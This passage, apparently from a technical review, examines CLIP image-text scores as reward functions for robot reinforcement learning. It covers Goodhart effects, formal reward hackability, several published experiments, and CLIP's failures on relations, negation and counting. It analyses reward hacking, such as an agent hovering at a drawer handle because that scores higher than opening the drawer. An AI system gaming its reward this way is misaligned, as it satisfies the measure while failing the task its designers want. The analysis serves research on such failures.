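Suppose the agent can choose how often to visit each of the ten states. It starts by visiting them all equally, which gives a 50% success rate, and then shifts its visits in whatever direction raises the average score fastest. At first, the open drawers and the near miss both gain visits from the shut drawers. By the time the agent stops visiting the shut drawers, it spends 80% of its time with the drawer open and 20% in the near miss, and the average score has risen from 0.25 to 0.284. The agent can then raise the score further only by moving visits from the open drawers to the near miss. This adds another 0.016 to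 the average score, bringing it to 0.30, but reduces success from 80% to zero.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why, in reinforcement learning generally, training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The frequencies with which an agent visits states have limits; for example, none can fall below zero. If the proxy is fairly close to the true reward, training on it usually helps until it reaches one of these limits. Training then has to continue in a different direction, which may lower the true reward. In 30,400 tests with small environments and random rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

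They also derive a rule for when to stop training, based on the largest possible angle between the two rewards. In the ten-state example the angle is about 43 degrees, and the rule would stop at exactly 80% success. In their experiments the rule always prevented the fall, but stopping early lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. To use the rule with CLIP, a designer would need to know how large the angle could be, which requires information about success in states the agent has not yet visited.

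Training may also end early for ordinary reasons, such as a limited budget or an algorithm that never finds the near miss, so a better algorithm or more training can make the result worse. Baumli and colleagues saw no fall in the true reward "within the training budget", but this doesn't show what would happen with longer training.

The near miss is also harmless if the agent cannot stay in it. If the gripper always slips off the handle after a moment, the highest score the agent can maintain is 0.28, which it gets when the drawer is open. Errors in the score can therefore go unnoticed in a simple environment with few reachable states. A robot with many joints can reach far more states, and a single high-scoring failure may be enough for the agent to learn that failure instead of the task.

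### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a higher proxy return could ever come with a lower true return. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

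Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every slightly different version of it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions based only on the current state, the set of policies that come close to the highest proxy return, and the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

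A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, where the rewards are the weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. If the set of policies is open, a small enough change of this kind gives a policy that is still in the set.

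A raw CLIP score ranks all policies in the same order as task success only if every success gets the same score and every failure gets the same lower score, apart from differences that amount to reward shaping. Real scores vary with the robot arm's pose and many other things, so nearly every CLIP reward is hackable in this sense.

A hackable score is not necessarily a bad reward. Suppose open drawers score 0.28 and shut drawers score 0.20 or 0.22, depending on where the arm is. A policy that has the drawer open half the time and otherwise scores 0.20 averages 0.24. Another that has it open only 45% of the time and otherwise scores 0.22 averages 0.247. The second policy scores higher despite having the drawer open less often, so the score and task success are a hackable pair of rewards. But an agent that maximises the score in long episodes will still keep the drawer open. Skalse and colleagues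 say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive".

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It does not cover *RoboCLIP*'s single score for a whole video, for instance, unless the state includes the video so far. It also does not apply to finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that orders the policies differently without giving them all the same return. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 paper on a related problem, adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line.)

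One example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that cleans more of those two never cleans fewer rooms overall. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

A training run also produces a finite list of policies. Rocamonde and colleagues trained their humanoid for 10 million steps and saved the policy every 128,000 steps, which makes about 78 policies. The theorem about open sets does not show that the CLIP reward misorders any of these policies, and the unhackable reward that the result for finite sets guarantees may not be the CLIP reward. Checking whether the CLIP reward orders the saved policies correctly requires measuring both their CLIP returns and their success rates.

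## Experiments in which CLIP rewards taught the task

CLIP rewards have taught agents skills, at least in simulation. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to kneel, sit in the lotus position and do the splits, using one sentence to describe each pose. Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find objects in a house and open apps on a phone. *Reward-Zero* reports that a CLIP reward helped a four-legged robot learn to walk to a target. All three papers conclude that the approach works, but they test it in different ways, and how far the results would apply to a drawer task depends on the details of those tests.

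### Simple tasks and realistic pictures

Rocamonde and colleagues started with two standard test problems, CartPole and MountainCar. The goal sentence for CartPole was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to reach the top, and the goal sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

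Success depends on the angle of the pole in CartPole and the position of the car in MountainCar, so the CLIP reward can be plotted against a single number in each. In CartPole the reward peaked when the pole was upright. In MountainCar it peaked roughly at the top of the hill, but it was so uneven along the way that no agent learned the task. With realistic textures on the mountain and the car, and with goal-baseline regularisation, the reward rose much as the hill does. Agents solved CartPole and the textured MountainCar 100% of the time for most regularisation strengths. The agent therefore needed a reward that rose steadily enough to learn from, as well as one that peaked in about the right place.

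The rules of MountainCar also helped, because a car that reaches the top stays there for the rest of the episode. It keeps collecting the highest score and gains nothing by stopping just short. The description of the setup also mentions a penalty for dropping the pole and a reward for reaching the top. These presumably belong to the true reward, which was used only for evaluation. If the agents had received them during training, the two successes would be weak evidence that CLIP rewards taught the tasks.

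The scene's appearance also affected how well the humanoid learned. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel with a success rate of 36%. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%, and adding a fixed camera pointing slightly downwards raised it to 100%. The last gain is small enough that it could be due to luck in training, but the jump from 36% to 91% is much harder to explain that way. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute it to CLIP's training on web images, which look more like the new colours than the old ones. The new colours may also make the robot's limbs easier to see, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, someone had to adapt the scene to the encoder, which is much harder in a real kitchen than in a simulator.

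### Eight poses

The main experiment used the raw score from ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model then publicly available. Every sentence began with "a humanoid robot" and was the first wording that Rocamonde and colleagues tried.

| Pose | Rest of the sentence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
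| Standing up | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 100 episodes of a single policy. For each pose, the researchers trained with four random seeds, saved about 78 policies per run, and evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward out of roughly 312.

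This choice hides how reliable the training is. If one run had learned to kneel and the other three had failed, the table could still show 100%. But a designer without a true reward could choose a policy the same way. The choice is also a demanding test of the score, because the policy with the highest CLIP reward is the most likely to have found a way to score highly while failing the task. For five of the eight poses, that policy had learned the right pose.

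A single rater, one of the paper's authors, estimated whether the robot held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps in every episode. The written criteria limited how lenient the rater could be. For example, kneeling required both knees on the floor, and hands that touched without the arms crossing did not count as crossed arms. An independent rater would have been better, especially for the 64%, where borderline poses could have affected the result. But bias probably doesn't explain the difference between 0% and 100%, and the researchers published videos of the trained robots.

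The researchers suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or even impossible. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and they conjecture that CLIP could not distinguish the poses. Further changes to the sentences and training settings brought no major improvement. Goal-baseline regularisation at a strength of 0.2 gave about the same results as no regularisation, and higher strengths made them worse.

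When a training run fails, either the score or the learning could be at fault. The robot may never have crossed its arms during training, for example, so even a perfect score could not have rewarded it for doing so. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, separate the two problems. They search millions of humanoid poses for one that scores highly for a sentence, then use a separately trained controller to move the humanoid into it. The score is at fault if the pose they find is wrong, and the controller is at fault if the pose is right but the humanoid doesn't reach it.

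Cachet and colleagues test 256 descriptions, some involving a box, with a larger encoder and three camera views. In one task, the score correctly identified a lifted box, but neither this controller nor an agent trained on many tasks at once managed to lift it. An agent trained only on that task did lift the box, with a fast approximation of the change in score as its reward. This is further evidence that an agent can learn a physical skill from such scores. For most of the 256 tasks, though, they measure results by the score itself, so their averages don't show how often the robot did what the description said.

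### Many goals in a house and on a phone

Kneeling takes one policy and one sentence. Baumli and colleagues gave a single agent a different goal in each episode, and evaluated it on goals that they had held out of its training. They used two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home that the agent sees through its own eyes, and its tasks come in three levels of difficulty:

- find an object and get as close to it as possible,
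- lift an object,
- pick up an object and put it down near another one.

In AndroidEnv, the agent operates an emulated phone by touching and swiping. In one set of tasks, it had to open common apps such as Gmail or the calculator. A larger set added fifty less familiar apps.

During training, the agents received only the yes-or-no CLIP reward, which compares the goal with a fixed list of rival goals. The true return rose along with the CLIP return in both environments, but a steady gap remained between them. Baumli and colleagues attribute this gap to errors in the CLIP reward. Part of it may instead arise because their plots compare the CLIP return on training goals with the true return on held-out goals, and an agent will often do worse on goals it hasn't practised, even with a perfect reward. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how often CLIP rewarded failures.

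Within the training budget, the true return never fell while the CLIP return kept rising. On the phone tasks, this may be partly because the tasks suit CLIP. An open app fills the screen, and identifying which of several apps a screenshot shows is close to image classification, which CLIP does well. The list of rival goals probably also covered many of the screens that an agent could mistake for success. Putting one object near another is less like classification, so progress on that task is stronger evidence that the reward can work for robots.

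Baumli and colleagues compared the true returns of agents trained with different wordings of the phone goals and found that more descriptive wordings worked better. A designer who has only CLIP cannot make this comparison and would have to rely on a general rule, such as describing the finished state.

### Putting the stages of a task in order

The plots for CartPole and MountainCar show how the score changes as the agent gets closer to its goal. *Reward-Zero* checks this for robot tasks, using frames from six successful episodes in the simulator ManiSkill. Two episodes are of opening a cabinet drawer, and the other four are of pushing a cube, inserting a peg into a hole, stacking one cube on another, and a four-legged robot walking to a target. The frames from each episode are taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion.

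The paper compares CLIP with three captioning pipelines, all based on the generative vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Method | Steps forward with a rising reward | Jumps from 0% to 100% detected | Episodes that rise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with a penalty for resembling the first frame | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Captions that also describe progress towards the goal | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
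| Captions written without knowing the goal | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Captions that list only completed actions | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

*Reward-Zero* presents this as a win for CLIP, which is clearly faster but leads the two better pipelines in accuracy by only one step out of 18. The last row contains zeros because the prompt offered the phrase "No actions completed" for doubtful cases, and the model used it for every frame.

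The penalty for resembling the first frame makes CLIP's results hard to interpret. The first frame has a similarity of 1 to itself, and every later frame has less, so the reward tends to rise as soon as anything changes. Suppose the final frame has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and let $\Delta g$ be the change in the goal score between them. With the method's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the minimum rise of 0.001 that the test requires, the jump counts as detected if

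$$0.7\,\Delta g + 0.3\,(1 - 0.9) > 0.001, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta g > -0.041$$

An episode can therefore pass even if the final picture's similarity to the goal sentence is 0.04 lower than the starting picture's. In the invented scores used earlier, the scores for an open and a shut drawer differed by only 0.02.

We can also work out what a score with no sense of the goal would achieve. Imagine that it always puts the first frame lowest, because of the penalty, and orders the other three at random. It detects all six jumps. It also gets the first step of every episode right, and each of the remaining twelve steps half of the time, which gives on average

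$$6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 12 = 12$$

of the 18 steps. About 36% of the time it would get 13 or more, and about 26% of the time at least two of the six episodes would rise throughout. CLIP's results are thus roughly what one would expect from a detector of change. The goal sentence may still have contributed something, but six episodes are too few to tell.

A better test would drop the penalty, or keep it and replace the sentence with a false one such as "the cabinet drawer is shut". The published comparison includes CLIP only with the penalty, while one of the caption pipelines detected all six jumps without one. Frames from failed attempts would also be useful, since a knocked-over cube also looks different from how it did at the start.

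The paper describes the scores for opening the drawer and for walking to a target as reliably monotonic, and attributes the weaker results on the peg and the cubes to how small those objects are in the picture. But three of the six episodes show the drawer or the walking robot, and the score rose throughout in only two of the six, so it failed to do so in at least one of those three.

### CLIP as an addition to a hand-written reward

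*Reward-Zero* compares PPO trained on a hand-written dense reward with PPO trained on the same reward plus the CLIP-based one. Over 2 million steps, adding the CLIP reward made the walking robot learn faster and reach its target more often, and made training more stable. By default, the CLIP reward was computed only every 25 steps.

This result supports using CLIP to supplement a reward that is already good. It is much weaker evidence that the CLIP score identifies the goal, because the hand-written reward already leads the robot to it. The penalty for resembling the first picture could also help on its own, by encouraging the robot to leave its starting position. Training with an unrelated sentence would show how much the correct sentence contributes.

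*Reward-Zero* also compares weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the completion bonus and finds 0.1 best. With real CLIP scores, that bonus should be close to zero at any of these weights, so either the weight scaled the whole added reward or the differences between the curves are mostly chance.

### What the successful tasks have in common

Of the three studies, only those by Rocamonde and colleagues and Baumli and colleagues trained agents on CLIP rewards alone. Both measured success independently of the reward, one through human judgement and the other through the simulator's state, and their successes show that a CLIP reward can be sufficient. The tasks have three things in common. A single picture can usually show whether the agent has succeeded. Success tends to look clearly different from what the agent would otherwise be doing, as kneeling does from standing. The agent also either has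 to stay in the goal state or finishes as soon as it gets there, so the way the reward is given suits the task.

CLIP rewards have worked less well on tasks without these features. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that running requires the legs to alternate, whereas a reward computed from single images encourages the robot to hold whichever pose looks most like running. Its method, which scores videos from several viewpoints, consistently did better than that of Rocamonde and colleagues across 19 humanoid and robot-arm tasks.

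*VLM-RL* (2024) describes a reward for simulated driving that combines CLIP scores with information about the vehicle, such as its speed. Its agents completed 93% of their test routes. When the researchers applied the method of Rocamonde and colleagues to the same problem, the car avoided collisions but averaged 0.2 km/h and never completed a route.

Opening a drawer falls in between. A single picture can show that a drawer is open, but it may differ little from a picture of a shut one, and an agent that receives the raw score as its reward may earn more by hovering at the handle than by opening the drawer. None of the three studies trained an agent to open a drawer with a CLIP reward alone.

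### Larger encoders

Rocamonde et al. and Baumli et al. both expect better models to solve many of the remaining problems. Their main evidence comes from comparing encoders of different sizes.

For the kneeling task, Rocamonde and colleagues compared RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and human labels fell smoothly as the models grew, but the success rate jumped from 0% for the three smaller models to 100% for the largest.

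A gradual improvement in the reward can produce such a sudden jump. In the earlier example of ten drawer states, the open drawers scored 0.28 and a near miss scored 0.30. Suppose better encoders raise the score for open drawers to 0.29 and then to 0.31, and leave the other scores unchanged. The EPIC distance falls steadily, from 0.37 to 0.33 to 0.28. But the near miss keeps the highest score until the second improvement, when an agent that finds the highest-scoring state and stays there goes from never succeeding to always succeeding. So a smooth trend in the distance isn't enough to predict how large an encoder a new task will need.

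The kneeling comparison covers only one pose and two random seeds. Even if half of all training runs with ViT-H-14 would succeed, two runs would both fail a quarter of the time, so the model size at which kneeling becomes learnable is uncertain. The labelled pictures behind the EPIC distances came from a run with the largest model, which may favour that model. The models also differed in training data as well as size, because RN50 came from OpenAI and the other three from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on a different dataset.

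Baumli and colleagues tested encoders from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in Playhouse. On a fixed set of recorded episodes, the larger encoders gave better combinations of precision and recall, and agents trained with their rewards earned higher true returns on held-out goals. This suggests that a designer can compare encoders on labelled recordings before training any agents. The encoders differed in architecture as well as size, but the simulator measured success, so the results did not depend on a rater.

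Other researchers have found a less regular pattern. In *VLM-RL*, four encoders from ViT-B-32 to ViT-bigG-14 scored the same side collision. The reward from the smallest stayed nearly flat at around −0.02, while the reward from the largest dropped sharply to −0.14 and recovered as the cars separated. The trained drivers did not improve in the same order:

| Encoder | How the trained agent drove |
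|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | completed about as many routes as the agent with the largest encoder, but more slowly |
| ViT-L-14 | fastest, with the most collisions |
| ViT-H-14 | fewest collisions, at about 2 km/h |
| ViT-bigG-14 | best balance of speed and safety |

A sharper reward for one collision evidently does not guarantee a better driver, and a mid-sized encoder can do worse than a small one.

*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also found no benefit from a larger encoder, in a driving task that requires the agent to limit a safety cost. Replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14 lowered the average return from 31.8 to 16.1 and raised the cost from 22.5 to 26.9. The difference in cost could be due to chance, since there were only five seeds for the smaller encoder and three for the larger. The lower return doesn't show that the agent drove worse, because returns include the CLIP-based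 bonus, which may have been smaller with the larger encoder.

An encoder's family may matter more than its size. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model learned to write drawing programs, with the similarity between the finished drawing and its description as the main reward. On a separate measure of how well the drawings matched their descriptions, the model scored 0.545 when trained with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.571 with CLIP ViT-L/14. Training with SigLIP gave higher scores at both sizes, though the large SigLIP model (0.589) did slightly worse than the base one (0.596). This is only indirect evidence about robots, because a drawing program is a single answer rather than a long series of movements.

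None of these control experiments used encoders from 2025, such as SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 or Perception Encoder. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses ViT-B/32, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) does use SigLIP 2 for rewards, but to train a generative vision-language model to zoom in on hazards in pictures. SigLIP 2 and another strong encoder, EVA-CLIP, brought moderate gains over the weaker encoders. The training method compares several attempts at the same picture, so the scores only have to rank those attempts roughly.

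*D&A* (2026) reports that robot rewards from generative models improve with the capability of the underlying model across four model families, with the best results from GPT-6 Astra. That trend may not hold for CLIP-style encoders, which compress a whole picture into one embedding before comparing it with the goal. Perception Encoder gives particular reason for doubt, because its final output does not readily provide the spatial information in its middle layers. Rocamonde and colleagues published their code, so repeating the kneeling experiment with a newer encoder should be fairly easy.

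## Distinctions that CLIP scores miss

The humanoid that Rocamonde and colleagues trained learned to kneel but not to cross its arms, and they suspect that CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. CLIP's training suggests a general reason for failures of this kind:

1. Training directly teaches the encoders only those distinctions that help to match images with captions within a batch.
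2. Success at a task often depends on distinctions that web captions seldom make.
3. A CLIP score can therefore be flat or wrong at the very point where a task succeeds or fails.

This argument does not apply to the many tasks whose goals captions are likely to mention. A caption may well mention that someone is kneeling, and a screenshot of Gmail often comes with the word "Gmail", so it is unsurprising that CLIP rewards could teach those goals. But few captions mention that a drawer is within 3 cm of a target position, that the red cube is on the green one rather than under it, or that nothing has fallen on the floor.

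Researchers have tested CLIP on such distinctions, mostly by giving it one picture and several captions that differ in a single respect. A reward instead compares many pictures with one sentence, but the results are still relevant. Suppose that, for any given picture, CLIP scores "the red cube is on the green cube" and "the green cube is on the red cube" equally. Both sentences then rank all pictures in the same order, so if the correct stack gets the higher reward under one sentence, the wrong stack gets it under the other.

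### Word order, relations and attributes

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced the ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) benchmark in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. Its relation test pairs a photo of a horse eating grass with the captions "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Its attribution test includes the captions "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The relation test has 23,937 items and the attribution test has 28,748. A model that ignored word order would get half of them right. CLIP got 63% on relations and 62% on attributes.

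CLIP does much worse on position than its overall 63%. On the 15,482 items that use "to the left of" or "to the right of", it was right 49% of the time. Over all 19,990 items about spatial relations in the published breakdown, its accuracy works out at 50%. A CLIP reward for a goal such as "the cup is to the left of the plate" would therefore probably do little to teach an agent which side to put the cup on.

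Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether matching pictures with captions requires word order. They shuffled all the words in the captions of 5,000 COCO photos and used each caption to search for its photo. CLIP ranked the right photo first for 20.5% of the shuffled captions, compared with 30.1% of the intact ones and 0.02% for guessing. The researchers call such losses marginal, which understates a drop of about a third. Still, a model can evidently do most of the matching without word order. Captions that differ only in word order rarely appear in the same random batch, so training does little to penalise a model for ignoring it.

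If easy training batches are the problem, harder ones should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding to the batch for each image a similar image with its own caption and a false caption made by swapping words or phrases in the true one. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations in ARO, up from CLIP's 63%, and 71% on attributes, up from 62%.

Some of this gain may have little to do with pictures, because one can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photo. The results for single relations are consistent with this. Swapping the two things in a caption with "wearing" usually produces nonsense, and NegCLIP raised accuracy on that relation from 47% to 99%. Accuracy on "inside" rose from 50% to 91%. Swapping the two things around "to the left of" produces an equally sensible caption, and accuracy on that relation stayed at 50%. Accuracy on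 "behind" fell from 56% to 29%.

Scoring plausible sentences higher is useless in a reward. The sentence describing the agent's task never changes, so its plausibility adds the same amount to every frame's score.

Hsieh and colleagues call tests of this kind hackable, and built another benchmark, SugarCrepe, to fix the problem. Its false captions are fluent and make sense, so a model has to use the picture. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports scores for both models.

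| Test | How the false captions differ | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | two things trade places | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes | two attributes trade places | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | four scrambled versions of the caption | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe, swap | two parts trade places | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| SugarCrepe, replace | one part gives way to another | 50% | 80% | 85% |
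| SugarCrepe, add | the caption gains a false detail | 50% | 73% | 87% |

NegCLIP keeps a clear lead on SugarCrepe, so it probably did learn something about pictures. CLIP's own results also differ by type in the way the argument predicts. It does best when a false caption names something else and worst when the words stay the same and only their arrangement changes. (Winoground, an earlier set of 400 hand-made items, also found image-text models near chance. But its items mix several difficulties, and Diwan and colleagues found that some require common sense or the recognition of unusual images.)

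NegCLIP's false captions also don't directly train the comparison needed for a reward, which is between images for one caption. They have no matching images, so they enter only the half of the loss that compares captions for one image. The other half gets harder only through the similar images, which are different photos from COCO and hardly ever show the same drawer in two positions.

### Negation

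A designer may also want to specify what should not be in the picture, such as water on the floor. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, test how well models handle such negation with a benchmark called NegBench. In its multiple-choice part, a model has to choose the correct description of an image from four options. The descriptions follow three patterns, "This image includes A", "This image does not include B" and "This image includes A but not B". A language model then rephrases them for variety.

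CLIP got 39% right on COCO photos, where guessing gives 25%. On VOC2007 photos, it got 82% when the right answer was a plain affirmation and only 3% when it was a plain negation. Ignoring the word "not" would explain a score that far below chance. For a photo of a dog with no cat, the right answer is "this image does not include a cat", but a model that ignores "not" picks "this image does not include a dog" because the photo shows a dog. With the goal "a table with no cup on it", the same error would reward a robot for leaving the cup where it is.

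One part of the benchmark is closer to how a reward works. The model has to find images that fit a sentence among 10,000 pairs of generated images, where only one image in each pair contains a certain object. Adding a negation to the sentence made all five tested models worse. Recall fell by 23.0% for NegCLIP and by 18.0% for ConCLIP, which was trained specifically on negation.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by writing "an empty table". That is harder for side effects, because the designer can't list everything that should stay unchanged.

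Negation also provides a fairly clean test of whether missing captions cause the failures. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 10 million web images with their ordinary captions, and its accuracy on the COCO questions fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. When they used the same images with captions that also mention absent objects, accuracy rose to 47.3%. Adding training on multiple-choice questions raised it to 54.4%, and training on those questions alone raised it to 59.4%. Since the images stayed the same, the improvement must come from the captions and the comparisons they made possible. This is good evidence for the argument, although the best version still got about four questions in ten wrong.

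The benefit for image search was smaller. When the query was a negated caption, the right COCO photo was among the first five results 48.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 57.8% after fine-tuning on negated captions. Fine-tuning on ordinary captions alone raised this to 54.5%.

Hard negatives of one kind do not seem to help with another. NegCLIP, which was trained on captions with swapped words, got only 28.6% of the COCO questions right, fewer than plain CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement from larger image encoders when they compared models with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and the newer SigLIP and AIMV2 also failed to beat CLIP. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models that answer multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy first falls and then rises with size. Scale may therefore help eventually, but that result does not show that it will help a model that only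 returns a cosine similarity.

### One vector for a whole scene

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no amount of data can solve these problems, because embeddings of length 1, compared by cosine, cannot represent objects, attributes, positions and negation correctly at the same time.

Their proof concerns a simplified world. It has no more kinds of object than the embeddings have numbers, no kind includes another, and one image and one text stand for each. The encoders may place every image and text wherever they like. The embeddings should meet four conditions:

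- A picture matches the names of the objects in it better than other names, and pictures of one object in different colours or places resemble each other more than pictures of different objects.
- The embeddings distinguish a red cube with a blue sphere from a blue cube with a red sphere.
- They distinguish the same objects in different positions.
- A sentence and its negation are less similar than any other two sentences, while "not a dog" and "not a cat" are more similar than "a dog" and "a cat".

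Kang and colleagues argue that meeting the condition on objects makes it impossible to meet any of the others. Let $x$ and $y$ be the embeddings of a cube and a sphere. The best place for a picture of both is as close as possible to $x$ and $y$ and as far as possible from all other objects. If the embeddings of all the objects add up to roughly zero, that place is

$$\frac{x + y}{\|x + y\|}$$

An attribute should change an object's embedding only slightly, because a red cube must remain more like a blue cube than like a sphere. They therefore write a red cube as $(1-\delta)\,x + p\,a$, where $a$ is the embedding of the word "red" and $\delta$ is small. With $b$ for "blue", a red cube and a blue sphere together give, apart from scaling,

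$$(1-\delta)(x + y) + p\,a + q\,b$$

If an image's embedding is the sum of vectors for the colors and shapes in it, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the same embedding as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. Any sentence then gets the same CLIP score with both pictures.

The sum would also lose the number of objects. By the same reasoning, three cups would have the embedding $3c/\|3c\|$, which is the same as that of one cup. A picture of $n$ different objects whose embeddings are at right angles to each other would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues observed a similar decline in CLIP itself. Beyond six to eight objects, a picture matched the names of its own objects about as well as random noise did. This would be a problem for rewards in most kitchens, which contain more objects than that.

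Kang et al. and Yuksekgonul et al. both cite earlier work in which image-text models counted poorly. CLIP is probably worse at larger numbers, since captions presumably mention two dogs far more often than seven. Paiss et al. tried to teach CLIP to count to ten, which assumes that an embedding can hold at least some information about number. A designer using CLIP to reward a task such as putting three cups in a drawer would have to check whether the score rises when the third cup goes in.

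The proof for negation starts from the requirement that a sentence and its negation be less similar than any other pair. If "a dog" and "a cat" have embeddings $d$ and $c$, then "not a dog" and "not a cat" must have the exact opposite embeddings, $-d$ and $-c$. The similarity of "not a dog" and "not a cat" is therefore $(-d)\cdot(-c) = d \cdot c$, the same as for "a dog" and "a cat", when it should be higher.

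Requiring a sentence and its negation to have opposite embeddings may be too strict, since a caption about dogs and its negation are both about dogs. Alhamoud and colleagues examined a text-only model that separates negated from affirmative captions well. In its embeddings, the kind of object varies along one direction and the presence of a negation along another.

The proof about attributes has a similar weakness. The condition on objects requires only that the right names score higher than the wrong ones, whereas the exact sum comes from making the lead as large as possible. A picture can sit slightly off the sum and still meet the condition. Let $s$ be the shared embedding of the two scenes, and give each scene and its caption a small component of their own, $e_1$ or $e_2$, at right angles to everything else:

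$$v_1 = \sqrt{0.99}\;s + 0.1\,e_1, \qquad v_2 = \sqrt{0.99}\;s + 0.1\,e_2$$

Each picture now has a cosine of 1 with its own caption and 0.99 with the other caption. Its scores with object names shrink by half a percent, so their order stays the same. At a logit scale of 100, the 0.01 lead gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for the right caption.

Real embeddings do contain such differences. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the colour or other attribute of a named object from CLIP's embedding of a computer-generated scene with two objects. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate for images and 99% to 100% accurate for captions on combinations of object and attribute that were absent from their training data. But the same CLIP model chose the right caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 58% of the time.

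Each encoder thus represents which colour belongs to which object, but the two do so in different ways, so the cosine similarity between their embeddings loses this information. Multiplying the text embeddings by a single learned matrix raised accuracy to between 94% and 97%. At least for attributes in simple scenes, this contradicts Kang and colleagues' practical conclusion that re-projecting the embeddings cannot help. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the matrix raised CLIP's accuracy from 62% to 74%, about the same as NegCLIP's. The image classifiers' accuracy fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in scenes with many.

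Position may be harder to fix. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on generated pictures of objects in different positions and also trained a small network to score its embeddings. Both attempts scored about 25% on a four-way test called WhatsUp, no better than guessing. A network given the similarity between every word and every patch of the picture reached 62.6%, so the patches evidently hold information about position that is hard to extract from the single embedding. But Koishigarina and colleagues report that their matrix improved on a spatial test when they trained it with spatial examples, so the question is open.

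CLIP's encoders learn more than matching requires, but the score reflects only what both represent in the same way. Matching within batches does little to align the rest, so a reward that uses the plain cosine gains nothing from it. The geometric argument still supports the weaker claim that if pictures of the same objects have to stay close together, the objects' arrangement can change the score only a little. A lead of 0.01 is no larger than the irrelevant variation in the earlier drawer example.

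SigLIP is trained with a different loss from CLIP, but this has not solved the problem. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, SigLIP did worse than CLIP on attributes in simple scenes (13.3% against 22.2%, where guessing would score 25%), on WhatsUp (26.0% against 31.9%) and on NegBench's COCO questions (26.3% against 39.2%). Those results don't show how SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 or Perception Encoder would do. SigLIP 2 seems the most likely of the three to improve on position, since part of its training was to predict captions for regions of a picture.

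### Camera angles, small objects and unfamiliar pictures

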